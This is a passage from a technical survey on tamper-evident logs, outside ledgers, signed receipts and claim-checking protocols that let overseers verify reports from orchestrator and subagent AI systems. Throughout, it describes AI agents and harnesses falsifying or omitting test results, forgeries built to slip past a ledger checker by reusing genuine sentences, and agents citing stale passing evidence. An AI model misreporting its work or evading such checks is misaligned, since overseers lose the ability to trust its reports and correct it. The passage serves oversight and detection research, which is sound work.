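Protection against a split view therefore depends on how far the groups of witnesses overlap. If one reader requires signatures from a of n witnesses and another requires b, they share at least a + b − n witnesses, and an honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories. With ten witnesses, readers who require only three signatures are safe if monitors collect at least eight, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. Valsorda gives the same figures. Requiring two of three signatures also guarantees only one shared witness, so a single dishonest witness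 is enough to allow a split view. Valsorda's own organisation runs both the keyserver's log and one of its three witnesses. That is fine for a demonstration, but the overseer of a suspect orchestrator should count only witnesses that the operator doesn't control.

Few public witnesses exist so far. Transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated machines held by custodians, but one team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Transparency.dev's witness page lists staging instances and describes the team's production witness as still in preparation. A company could also recruit its own witnesses, such as its auditor or its largest customer.

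### A standard for any signed statement

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea of certificate logs to signed statements of any kind. The standard is usually called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement about a product, and a transparency service checks the signature, applies its registration policy and adds the statement to its log. The service then returns a signed proof of inclusion, called a receipt, that anyone can check offline. The receipt shows only that the statement is in the log, not that the event it describes took place.

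The log must include the registration policy so that an auditor can reconstruct which rules applied when a statement was submitted. The standard's examples include security test results, and a signed result for module 7 would fit the format fairly easily.

SCITT is an IETF Proposed Standard, which makes it more established than the individual drafts for agent logs. It requires that everyone with access to a log see the same sequence of statements, but lets whoever builds the service decide how to ensure this. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that applies the standard to agents, overstates this requirement as a guarantee that two readers cannot receive different versions. An overseer still has to find out whether a particular service has witnesses or some equivalent.

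Emirdag's draft assigns the log to an independent custodian with no financial interest in the agents' behaviour. The agents' operator signs the records, and the custodian rejects any that don't continue the chain. However, the draft requires records only for "material actions" such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. Testing a module does not clearly qualify, so an operator could follow the draft and register none of the 40 tests. Each record can also be added only after the previous one in its chain, which is awkward for subagents that work in parallel. This version of the draft expired in October 2026.

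*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) registers agents' signed, hash-chained records with a SCITT service, so that a reader can detect whether the end of a chain is missing or a second version of it exists. Another draft submitted to the IETF also covers actions that were blocked before they took effect.

### Who watches a subagent's entries

Certificate logs work because site owners have a strong reason to read them, but even owners miss bad entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and alerts customers to suspicious entries in them, yet it learned of the problem only in September 2025, from outsiders, and mishandled the first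 two reports. Its alerts ignored certificates for numerical addresses, its filters could not handle the number of legitimate certificates, and it had not turned on alerts for all of its own names because they produced too many unneeded alerts. The certificates came from internal tests at Fina, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

An agent log would be harder to monitor for false entries than a certificate log. Cloudflare can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it asked for, but a false pass for module 7 looks like any other pass. Subagent 7 saw the test fail, but it stops running when its task ends, and it may be the source of the false entry. The orchestrator is itself under suspicion. The customer has good reason to care but may have no access to the test output. The overseer could check the entry, but relied on the orchestrator's report to avoid reading 40 transcripts.

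A monitoring program could do part of the work by comparing the log with the orchestrator's report. If the entry for module 7 is accurate and the report is not, the program will find the conflict. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to make such searches efficient, in which nodes can carry summaries of the entries below them and the hashes cover those summaries. If each node held a count of failures, the root of the payments log would show three, and a reader could follow the branches with non-zero counts to modules 7, 19 and 31. Someone still has to check the counts, because an operator could record a zero for a branch that contains a failure.

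Most current logs have no verifiable index. A monitor of Valsorda's keyserver, for example, has to download the entire log to be sure of seeing every entry for one user. Valsorda and others are working on verifiable indexes and expected to have them ready for production by the end of 2026.

### Private contents

Agents' records can contain source code, customer data and passwords, which nobody should publish in a log that can never delete anything. The usual solution is to log only hashes of the records. SCITT allows an issuer to sign the hash of a statement when the statement is too large or sensitive to send.

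A plain hash can still reveal a short record. If the entry for module 7 must read either "module 7: PASS" or "module 7: FAIL", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Guessing also recovers a phone number or an email address from its hash. Emirdag's draft has this weakness because it replaces a redacted value with an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the original. Ghosh instead adds 32 random bytes, called a salt, to the data before computing the logged value. An outsider who doesn't know the salt cannot test guesses, and the operator can later reveal one record and its salt without exposing the others. Destroying both the record and the salt comes close to deletion, because nobody can then confirm what the record contained.

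Logging only a hash also makes it easy to hide a failure, because the overseer can't use the hash of module 7's test output if the output is gone. Valsorda saves the original data before adding its hash to the log, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the data was lost or deliberately withheld. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed limits on agents' actions, logs hashes of sensitive values so that operators needn't keep personal data in bulk, but a value can be disclosed later only if somebody has kept it. Someone who gains nothing from losing the payments test output should keep it.

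Encryption is an alternative. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of every event and lets users disclose events one at a time. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes publishing records of less than half a kilobyte each that only the agent's owner can decrypt. Outsiders can still see which service signed a record and which access token the agent used, so they can tell roughly how active an agent is. If the owner loses the key, the records become permanently unreadable. No service had adopted the protocol when Figuera described it.

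*Right to History* (2026) keeps a certificate-style log on the agent owner's machine and publishes none of it. The log helps an owner who distrusts the agent, but not a customer who distrusts the owner.

### False and missing entries

A proof of inclusion, like a signature, does not show that an entry is true. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Inclusion also does not show that an entry is the latest on its subject, which is why outdated passes got through Ghosh's checks.

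Missing entries are harder to deal with, because an orchestrator that wants to hide a failure never has to show it to anyone. Someone with a false certificate, by contrast, has to show it to browsers to benefit from it, and browsers demand evidence of logging, so the forger must put the certificate in a log where its victim can find it. An overseer can refuse any pass that lacks an inclusion proof, which forces false passes into the log under somebody's signature, but the orchestrator can still leave failures out. The rule exposes those omissions only when the overseer knows how many results to expect, for example because the orchestrator registered all 40 assignments in advance.

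An operator can give an incomplete answer to a search even when the log is complete. Figuera describes an operator who finds 20 matching records and returns only ten, each of which passes every check. To guard against this, the reader can download the whole log, query several independent logs that hold the same records, or demand a signed statement that the answer is exhaustive. The payments run has only 40 entries, so the overseer can download them all.

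Designers disagree about whether to promise that a log is complete. *Mandato* is said to let an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator, whereas *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The second position is the sound one, because an auditor can use a log's hashes to detect a removed record but not an action that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim of complete logging needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action has to reach. An auditor then compares the two records. In the payments run, the second record could be the test server's own list of the runs it started, which would include module 7's run even if nobody had registered the result.

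## Recording by a party outside the agent

Zhao's second record would expose false entries as well as missing ones. To check the log for module 7, the overseer of the payments test needs an account of the same run that the log's author did not write. That account has to come from an outside recorder, a process that neither the agent nor its harness can write to, because neither a signature nor a closer reading of the log can supply it.

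### Machines that log each other's messages

The idea comes from work on distributed systems, in which machines with different owners cooperate without trusting each other. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, had every machine keep a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Suppose subagent 7 and the orchestrator run on separate machines, and subagent 7 reports that its test failed:

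1. Subagent 7's machine logs the outgoing message and attaches a signed hash of its log.
2. The orchestrator's machine logs the incoming message with that signed hash, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each machine forwards the hashes it received to the other machine's witnesses.
4. The witnesses request the log and check that one unbroken chain matches every hash the machine has signed.
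5. They feed the logged inputs to a clean copy of the machine's software and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

These witnesses do more than the witnesses of a transparency log, because they read the entries.

If the orchestrator's machine later drops the failure message, its log no longer matches the hash in its acknowledgement. It can't invent a message from subagent 26, since the entry would need subagent 26's signed hash. If it doesn't acknowledge the failure message, the witnesses mark it as suspect until it responds, but they can't prove misconduct because a slow network looks the same.

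The scheme works if every machine has at least one honest witness or is honest itself. Guaranteeing this in all cases takes a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits the system to a few hundred. Haeberlen and colleagues show that accepting a small risk makes it much cheaper. If at most a share φ of the N machines is faulty, and P is the accepted probability that some machine has only faulty witnesses, each machine needs

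ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses, rounded up. For an orchestrator and 40 subagents, with φ = 10% and P = 1%, that is four witnesses each.

Two parts of the scheme are hard to apply to AI agents. Replaying a log requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually don't. The scheme also needs separate machines with separate keys. One harness often runs the orchestrator and all its subagents, so that harness would hold all 41 keys and could make the 41 logs agree.

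No system of this kind can verify from messages alone that a report is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its messages look correct, and only another source of weather data can expose the error. For the payments run, a useful second account therefore has to cover the tests themselves as well as the messages about them.

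### What agent frameworks record today

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the record of it. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove that conduct.

An initial audit of the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Cline, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but in each case the framework wrote the log itself. The other 13 kept no such log. A language model judged the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but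 not this one. The audit left out Claude Code because its source was not public.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would help. They modified Aider, a coding agent, so that its harness wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph in which the agent supposedly re-ran all the tests and saw them pass. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because nobody changed the records after they were written.

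Records can also be incomplete when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5. If subagent 19 used this harness and asked for three tests at once, its record would contain only the call it made after the rejection. Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

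### How well readers detect a false record

To test whether a careful reader could still notice that something is wrong, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, eight based on real production failures and six from a standard collection of software bugs. Of the runs, 140 used Claude Sonnet 5, 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 used GPT-5.5, which was tested on only three of the harnesses.

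Three models and a panel of volunteers read records from the Claude-driven runs and tried to name the fault the agent was working on and judge whether anyone had altered the record. For the second task, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. They refined these edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The results therefore apply to careful forgeries.

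The models also quoted the passages that supported their answers. A program identified who had written each passage and calculated the share of the evidence that did not come from the agent's own words. The table compares that share with the model's estimate of it. All figures are percentages.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence beyond the agent's words | Reader's own estimate | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
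|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 69 | 87 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 41 | 96 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 48 | 94 | 49 | 20 |
| Human majority | 79 | – | – | 37 | 10 |

The records were useful for diagnosis, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. But every model overestimated by 18 to 55 points how well its evidence was supported. An overseer who asks a model which parts of a log to trust is therefore likely to get an overconfident answer.

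Gemini flagged the most altered records, but it also flagged many clean ones. The gap between the percentages of altered and clean records it flagged is 43.5 points before rounding, the same as Claude's. Neither is good enough for the payments test. If someone had altered three of the 40 records, a reader with Claude's rates would flag one or two of them, along with about two of the 37 clean ones. A reader with Gemini's rates would probably flag all three and 15 clean ones.

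Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether Aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14). More capable readers will probably notice more contradictions, but a record can leave out a reply without contradicting itself.

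The invented paragraph was easier to detect, but only when the researchers asked Claude whether the record was faithful. Claude then flagged all 14 cases. When they asked only what had happened in the run, as an overseer does when asking a model to summarise a log, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues instead keep a second log, the ledger, at two points that a harness can't bypass. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Another recorder, on the machine where the agent works, logs each process that starts, its exit code and every file change. The ledger is hash-chained, and an outside service timestamps it.

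A program then compares the two accounts entry by entry. If L is the set of entries in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, it computes two differences:

- L − R, the entries that the record leaves out
- R − L, the entries that the record adds

If a harness changes "module 7: FAIL" to "module 7: PASS", the failure should appear in L − R and the pass in R − L. The program matches text and doesn't judge whether an entry is plausible. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file into entries. Most formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages.

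The next table gives the results. "False alarms" counts clean records in which the program wrongly reported an added entry.

| Test | Alterations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude-driven runs, with the original record available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| DeepSeek-driven runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
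| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the second test, 15 of the 17 misses came from SWE-agent's records, on which the researchers had computed only L − R. The third test is closer to what an overseer would face, because the program had no original to compare with and nobody had written the basic rules with those records in mind. The program found all 28 rewrites, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 additions.

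The program's false alarms are harder to interpret. Most occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy never receives it. An exemption for this case reduced the number, but the researchers had extended it after reading the records. They therefore committed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, and the check for added entries then raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly flagged some of SWE-agent's records for missing tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared clean records with the ledgers of different runs, and the program flagged every mismatched pair.

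A forger who knows the rules is harder to catch. The researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. In the payments test, an agent could copy "all tests passed" from an early run to the end of its record after a later run had failed. A stricter rule, under which each ledger entry can support only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from Cline.

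Giving a reader the ledger does not replace this comparison. The three models named the fault about as often with the ledger as without it. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped readers find alterations.

### When the harness deceives the model too

A proxy can log only what the harness sends through it. Suppose the test of module 7 fails, and the harness changes the output to a pass before sending it to the model. The model then receives the same false result that appears in the record and the proxy's log, so comparing them does not reveal the change.

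Dai and colleagues created this situation in 14 runs, and it misled a model that had access to the ledger. But the recorder on the agent's machine had logged the test program's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the tests passed. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs. For the payments test, this makes the exit codes of the 40 test programs the most useful part of the ledger. Exit codes reveal much less when a program ends normally but its final output is falsified, because they don't contain the output's text.

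All of this assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the recorders separate database accounts and blocked every network connection except the one to the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. An operator who controls the ledger could still rewrite it, but the model provider holds a copy of the traffic that the operator can't change. The provider's copies of all 708 calls in those runs matched the ledger byte for byte.

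An operator who wants such a ledger has to route all model traffic through the proxy and install the recorder on every machine where agents work. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because the researchers kept every rewritten version of the files. An overseer outside the company also needs the model provider to keep and release its copies.

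The study covers five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, all under one operator, and did not test an orchestrator with subagents. In principle the method suits delegation well, because a subagent's final message passes through the proxy twice, first as the subagent's output and then as part of the orchestrator's input. If the two versions differ, something changed the message. But the ledger would have to identify which of 41 agents made each call, and it would not record calls from a subagent that runs on another company's machines.

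### Receipts from the service that acts

Many of an agent's actions are requests to other organisations' services, such as a payment processor or a cloud provider. These services see the request and carry it out, so they can record it independently. Figuera proposes that they issue receipts, through a protocol called Sello:

1. The agent calls the service and presents an authorisation token. The token contains the owner's encryption key under the issuer's signature, so the agent can't substitute another key.
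2. The service carries out the action or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the status, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs it with its own key.
4. The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

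Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt. If someone steals the key, the owner rejects receipts that entered the log after the key was revoked. The owner uses the log's clock for this because a thief could backdate the time in the receipt itself. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

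In the payments example, a separate test server could sign a receipt for module 7's test run. The receipt's status field can be "success", "error" or "denied", and it describes the agent's request, so a server that ran the test properly and reported that the module failed might reasonably sign "success". To learn the test result, the overseer needs the test output that matches the hash in the receipt.

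If subagent 7 runs the test in its own workspace instead, no outside service is involved to issue a receipt. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation. An owner who finds no receipt for module 26 can't tell whether its test never started or ran somewhere that doesn't issue them. Figuera suggests that designated services could send the owner regular signals during a session, so that a missing signal would be evidence, but has not built this.

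A service can also sign a false receipt, or sign the same event twice. When an action involves several services, the owner can check that all of them recorded it, but this helps only if at least one of them is honest.

The main obstacle is that the services have to do the work, while the agents' owners benefit. Each service has to hold a signing key, produce receipts and publish them, and someone has to maintain a trustworthy list of the services' keys. Figuera sees three possible incentives: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, and customers who will pay more for services that provide receipts. Signet, an open-source project, already has a more modest version, in which a tool server signs its responses with its own key but doesn't publish them in a public log.

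### Recording an action before it takes effect

If a program crashes after an action but before the log entry, the action goes unrecorded. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) avoids this by writing the log entry first. An agent proposes an action and states the relevant facts, such as the amount of a payment. A gate then applies fixed rules to facts already in a signed, hash-chained log to decide whether to allow the action. If the rules require approval from a person or a checking program, the approval or refusal is logged too. The action can proceed only after the decision is saved to disk.

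The orchestrator could propose releasing the payments program, and the gate would allow it only if the log held 40 passes. With 36 passes, three failures and one missing result, the gate would refuse, whatever the orchestrator had told the overseer. An auditor could later recompute the decision from the log without running the model again, so part of PeerReview's replay idea would still work.

How firmly Janus enforces this depends on how the agent connects to it. An agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In that case, a proxy in front of the tool holds each request until the decision is recorded, so the tool never receives a refused request. If the agent instead connects through a Python library inside its own program, the program is supposed to wait for the decision, but Janus can't stop it from going ahead after a refusal.

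Arslan tested the library route with a simulated lending desk, 50 invented loan applications and a limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions included the limit, the model turned down every oversized loan and Janus made no difference. When only Janus's rules contained the limit, the model approved six oversized loans. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it. This result follows from the design, because a separate program compared each amount with the limit. Arslan notes that the same three-line check would have protected the agent without Janus. Beyond that check, Janus contributes a signed record of each refusal and the reasons for it.

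The gate relies on the facts the agent declares. One application asked for €40,000 but contained text that led the model to declare €4,000. In a stress test that approved every application, Janus paid it. A gate on the payments release would therefore need to get its test results from an outside recorder, not the subagents.

Arslan also found a flaw in an early version. A person could approve a payment of 100, the agent could change the amount to 1,000,000 while the approval was pending, and the system would apply the approval to the new amount. The audit passed because each entry was valid on its own. Arslan fixed this by tying each approval to the exact proposal, then closed five ways around the fix. An overseer who approves a release needs the same protection, or the orchestrator could swap in a different build after the approval.

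Waiting for the log added a median delay of 5.4 milliseconds for one action at a time on an empty log, 23 to 27 milliseconds with 64 at once, and 66 milliseconds with 256. To test crashes, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log's integrity.

To use the stronger route, an operator has to put the proxy in front of every tool that matters and make sure agents can't reach those tools another way. Changing the lending application took 34 lines of code with the proxy and 45 with the library. Janus runs on a single machine, its operator holds the signing key, and nobody except Arslan has deployed it.

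### Reasoning that is never written down

A proxy records what a model reads and writes, and a service or gate records what an agent asks it to do. None of them can record reasoning that a model never puts into words. This gap is likely to grow. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

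An overseer can establish that a report is false without knowing the reasoning behind it. The missing reasoning matters more when every entry in the ledger is true. For example, a subagent might expect a thorough test of its module to fail and choose an easier one without recording why. The ledger would accurately show the test, its exit code and the pass. To discover the problem, the overseer would have to examine whether the test was adequate.

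## Checking the orchestrator's report against the records

An outside ledger can show that the test of module 7 failed, but the ledger still has to be compared with the orchestrator's report that the test passed. Doing this by hand would take the time that the report was meant to save. Software can do it reliably only when both are in a form it can match, and orchestrators usually write their reports in free text.

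AI models can check free text, but they make mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Its detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, reads each report together with the log of the work it describes. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

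A model that sees less evidence can instead fail to accept much of the work that succeeded. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, a judge read the agents' transcripts but not the state of the system they worked on. In runs without an injected fault, it accepted no unfinished task, but it failed to accept 20 of 33 successful file transfers and all 40 successful deletions.

Agents can instead report claims in a fixed format, such as "this test command passed on module 7", and attach the records that support each one. A program can then compare each claim with its records field by field.

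### Signed tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the harness issue a receipt for every tool call. A receipt contains:

- its own number and the name of the tool
- hashes of the input and the output
- the number of results, and key facts from the output such as names or prices
- the time and duration of the call
- a message authentication code, which the harness computes with a secret key

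The harness makes the call, signs the receipt, and passes the output and the receipt's number to the model. The model never receives the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

When the model answers, it tags each claim with a receipt number and a category, such as direct tool output, inference, outside source or absence. Basu takes the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. The category determines how the program checks the claim. For example, if an orchestrator reports that a search of the test results found no failures, the program looks up the receipt and checks that the search returned nothing.

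Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The check added about 12 milliseconds per answer and raised false alarms on 4% of clean answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87%. The two figures should match, because each type was equally common. The errors were edits to correct answers, and agents' own mistakes may be subtler. The check also depends on models supplying tags, which Claude did about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The system treats an untagged answer as having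 no evidence.

Basu's printed formula for the signature covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the count or the key facts, although the accompanying text lists the count as covered. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change three failures to zero and the signature would still match. To catch the change, a checker would have to compare the receipt with the original output, whose hash the signature covers. Customers outside the company have a further problem, because anyone who has the key needed to check a receipt can also forge one.

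The harness has to issue receipts for the subagents' own calls as well as the orchestrator's. Starting subagent 7 is a single tool call whose output is whatever subagent 7 sends back, so a receipt for that call can prove that subagent 7 reported a pass, but not that the test passed. Where the harness can't issue receipts for a subagent's calls, for instance because another company runs the subagent, Basu uses independent checks instead, such as fetching cited web pages again and repeating calculations. These take 200 to 500 milliseconds. In the payments example, the equivalent would be rerunning module 7's test, which could take much longer.

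### Tying a claim to the right record

A report can contain a genuine receipt and still be false, for example if the orchestrator cites module 8's record for module 7.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) hash the exact claim together with the passage it cites, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer. When they swapped these parts between claims, runs and versions, the combined check caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. A system that kept citations and an execution log separately caught only 18% of the swaps that moved a citation to another claim.

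The binding shows which record the agent cited, but not whether the record supports the claim. A simple rule that looked for shared words accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to get past it. A stricter evaluator accepted 7% of unsupported claims, and 9% when the type of error was new to it. Software can check claims without having to judge whether a record supports them if each type of claim has an exact rule for which records prove it.

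### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages or PCM, sets such rules for four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved a request, that the agent reached a particular web host, and that it wrote a particular file. Suppose subagent 7 uses it to report on its test:

1. Subagent 7 submits the test command to the signer, which holds the keys and keeps the log. The signer logs whether it allows the command, refuses it or refers it to a person.
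2. An executor, which is a program outside the agent's control, runs the command and sends the result directly to the signer. The signer marks this record T2. If subagent 7 runs the test itself and reports the result, the signer marks the record T1.
3. Subagent 7 writes its claim and attaches the log records that support it, each with an inclusion proof.
4. The signer adds the time and a random number and signs the whole message, evidence included. It refuses to sign for anyone but the agent that made the request, but it does not check the claim.
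5. The receiver's software checks the signature, the proofs and the records, and gives each claim a verdict. It doesn't need to contact the sender or the signer.

The signer chooses between T1 and T2 based on who reported the result, so an agent can't change the choice by writing "T2" in its own report.

A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *proven* if a valid record from someone other than the agent shows exactly what the agent claims. It is *unproven* if there is no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the records are inconclusive. It is *failed* if the claim breaks the format's rules, if the evidence fails verification, or if the attached records don't show the claimed event. The table applies these rules to the claim that module 7 passed.

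| Evidence attached | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Unproven |
| Subagent 7's own report of a pass (T1) | Unproven |
| The executor's record of the failed test (T2) | Failed |
| The executor's record of module 8's pass (T2) | Failed |
| The executor's record of an earlier pass on module 7 (T2) | Proven |

Separating "unproven" from "failed" protects honest agents that have lost their evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software marked all of them as unproven and rejected none.

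The software also gives a verdict on the whole message. It rejects the message if any claim fails. If none fails but some are unproven, it returns "accept-unproven", meaning the receiver should treat the unproven part as the sender's word. An overseer can turn on a strict mode that rejects messages without a proven claim of a required type, but one such claim is enough. A proven pass for module 8 would therefore let through an unproven pass for module 7, with only an "accept-unproven" verdict. The overseer's software should check the verdict on each claim as well as the one on the message.

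PCM is awkward for an orchestrator to use. The evidence in a message has to come from the sender's own run, so an orchestrator can't cite the records of its subagents' tests. Each message also names its recipient, and the overseer's software would reject one addressed to the orchestrator unless the overseer used an audit mode that skips the recipient check. The simplest solution is for all 40 subagents to send their messages directly to the overseer's software. The orchestrator would still write the summary, but the overseer wouldn't need the summary to find out which tests passed.

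PCM is easier to introduce than Figuera's receipts because it needs only a signer and an executor, whereas the receipts have to come from the services that agents call. However, if the agents' operator runs both the signer and the executor, a customer has to trust the operator.

### How many false messages PCM accepts

To test PCM, Ghosh built 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were false, in 16 ways. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. The next table compares PCM with other protocols, starting with Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for messages between agents that leaves the receiver to check whether their content is true.

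| Protocol | What the receiver can check | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing about the content | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | Who the sender is | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether the cited records are in a log | 550 |
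| Verifiable Intent | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of the above for these three | 365 |
| PCM | Whether outside records prove each claim | 10 |

Authentication does little to protect against a sender who lies. SCITT catches forged evidence but has no rule that connects a claim to a record, so an agent can cite a genuine record in support of a false claim. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are payment protocols and were not designed to show whether a test passed.

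Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, built both the protocol and the benchmark, and Ghosh chose the types of lie. Ghosh wrote models of the six deployed protocols from their specifications and tested those instead of the protocols' own software. The first version of the benchmark exposed flaws in PCM, which accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh repaired three of them, added messages to test the repairs and ran the benchmark again, so the final score partly reflects cases that PCM had been adjusted to handle. Even then, PCM missed both targets set beforehand, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. The other two were web requests that had reached the host and received a "not found" reply, which the executor logged as an error.

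The comparison still supports the main design choice. All 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report came out as unproven. This result follows from who writes the records, so it does not depend on which messages the benchmark contains.

### Evidence that has gone out of date

Five of the 10 messages that PCM wrongly accepted cited a passing test run from before the suite failed. In the other five, the agent wrote a file, later changed it, and cited the earlier version. A PCM claim states that something happened, not that it is still true. The software looks for any record that supports the claim, so the earlier pass would prove it even if the sender also attached the later failure.

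Agents can rely on outdated evidence without meaning to deceive. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test entry that succeeded just before the fault returned, then reported the fault resolved. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a similar mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reported that its finished program worked on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

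For now, Ghosh advises receivers to set a maximum age for evidence, to refuse evidence older than the last known change, and to compare the hash of any file they hold with the hash in the claim. The overseer of the payments test could refuse any result produced before the code last changed.

Ghosh has also designed two repairs for a later version of PCM. In one, the signer adds the number and hash of the agent's latest record to each message, and the agent must disclose every record from the claimed event up to that point. This takes about 1 KB per record and would expose a later failure in the same agent's run. It wouldn't expose a change that subagent 8 made to code that module 7 also uses, because that change would be in subagent 8's run.

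The other repair suits the payments test better. The executor copies a specific version of the code into a new directory that no agent can write to, runs the test there and records the version's identifier. The overseer then checks that all 40 results carry the identifier of the version due for release.

### Registering every assignment in advance

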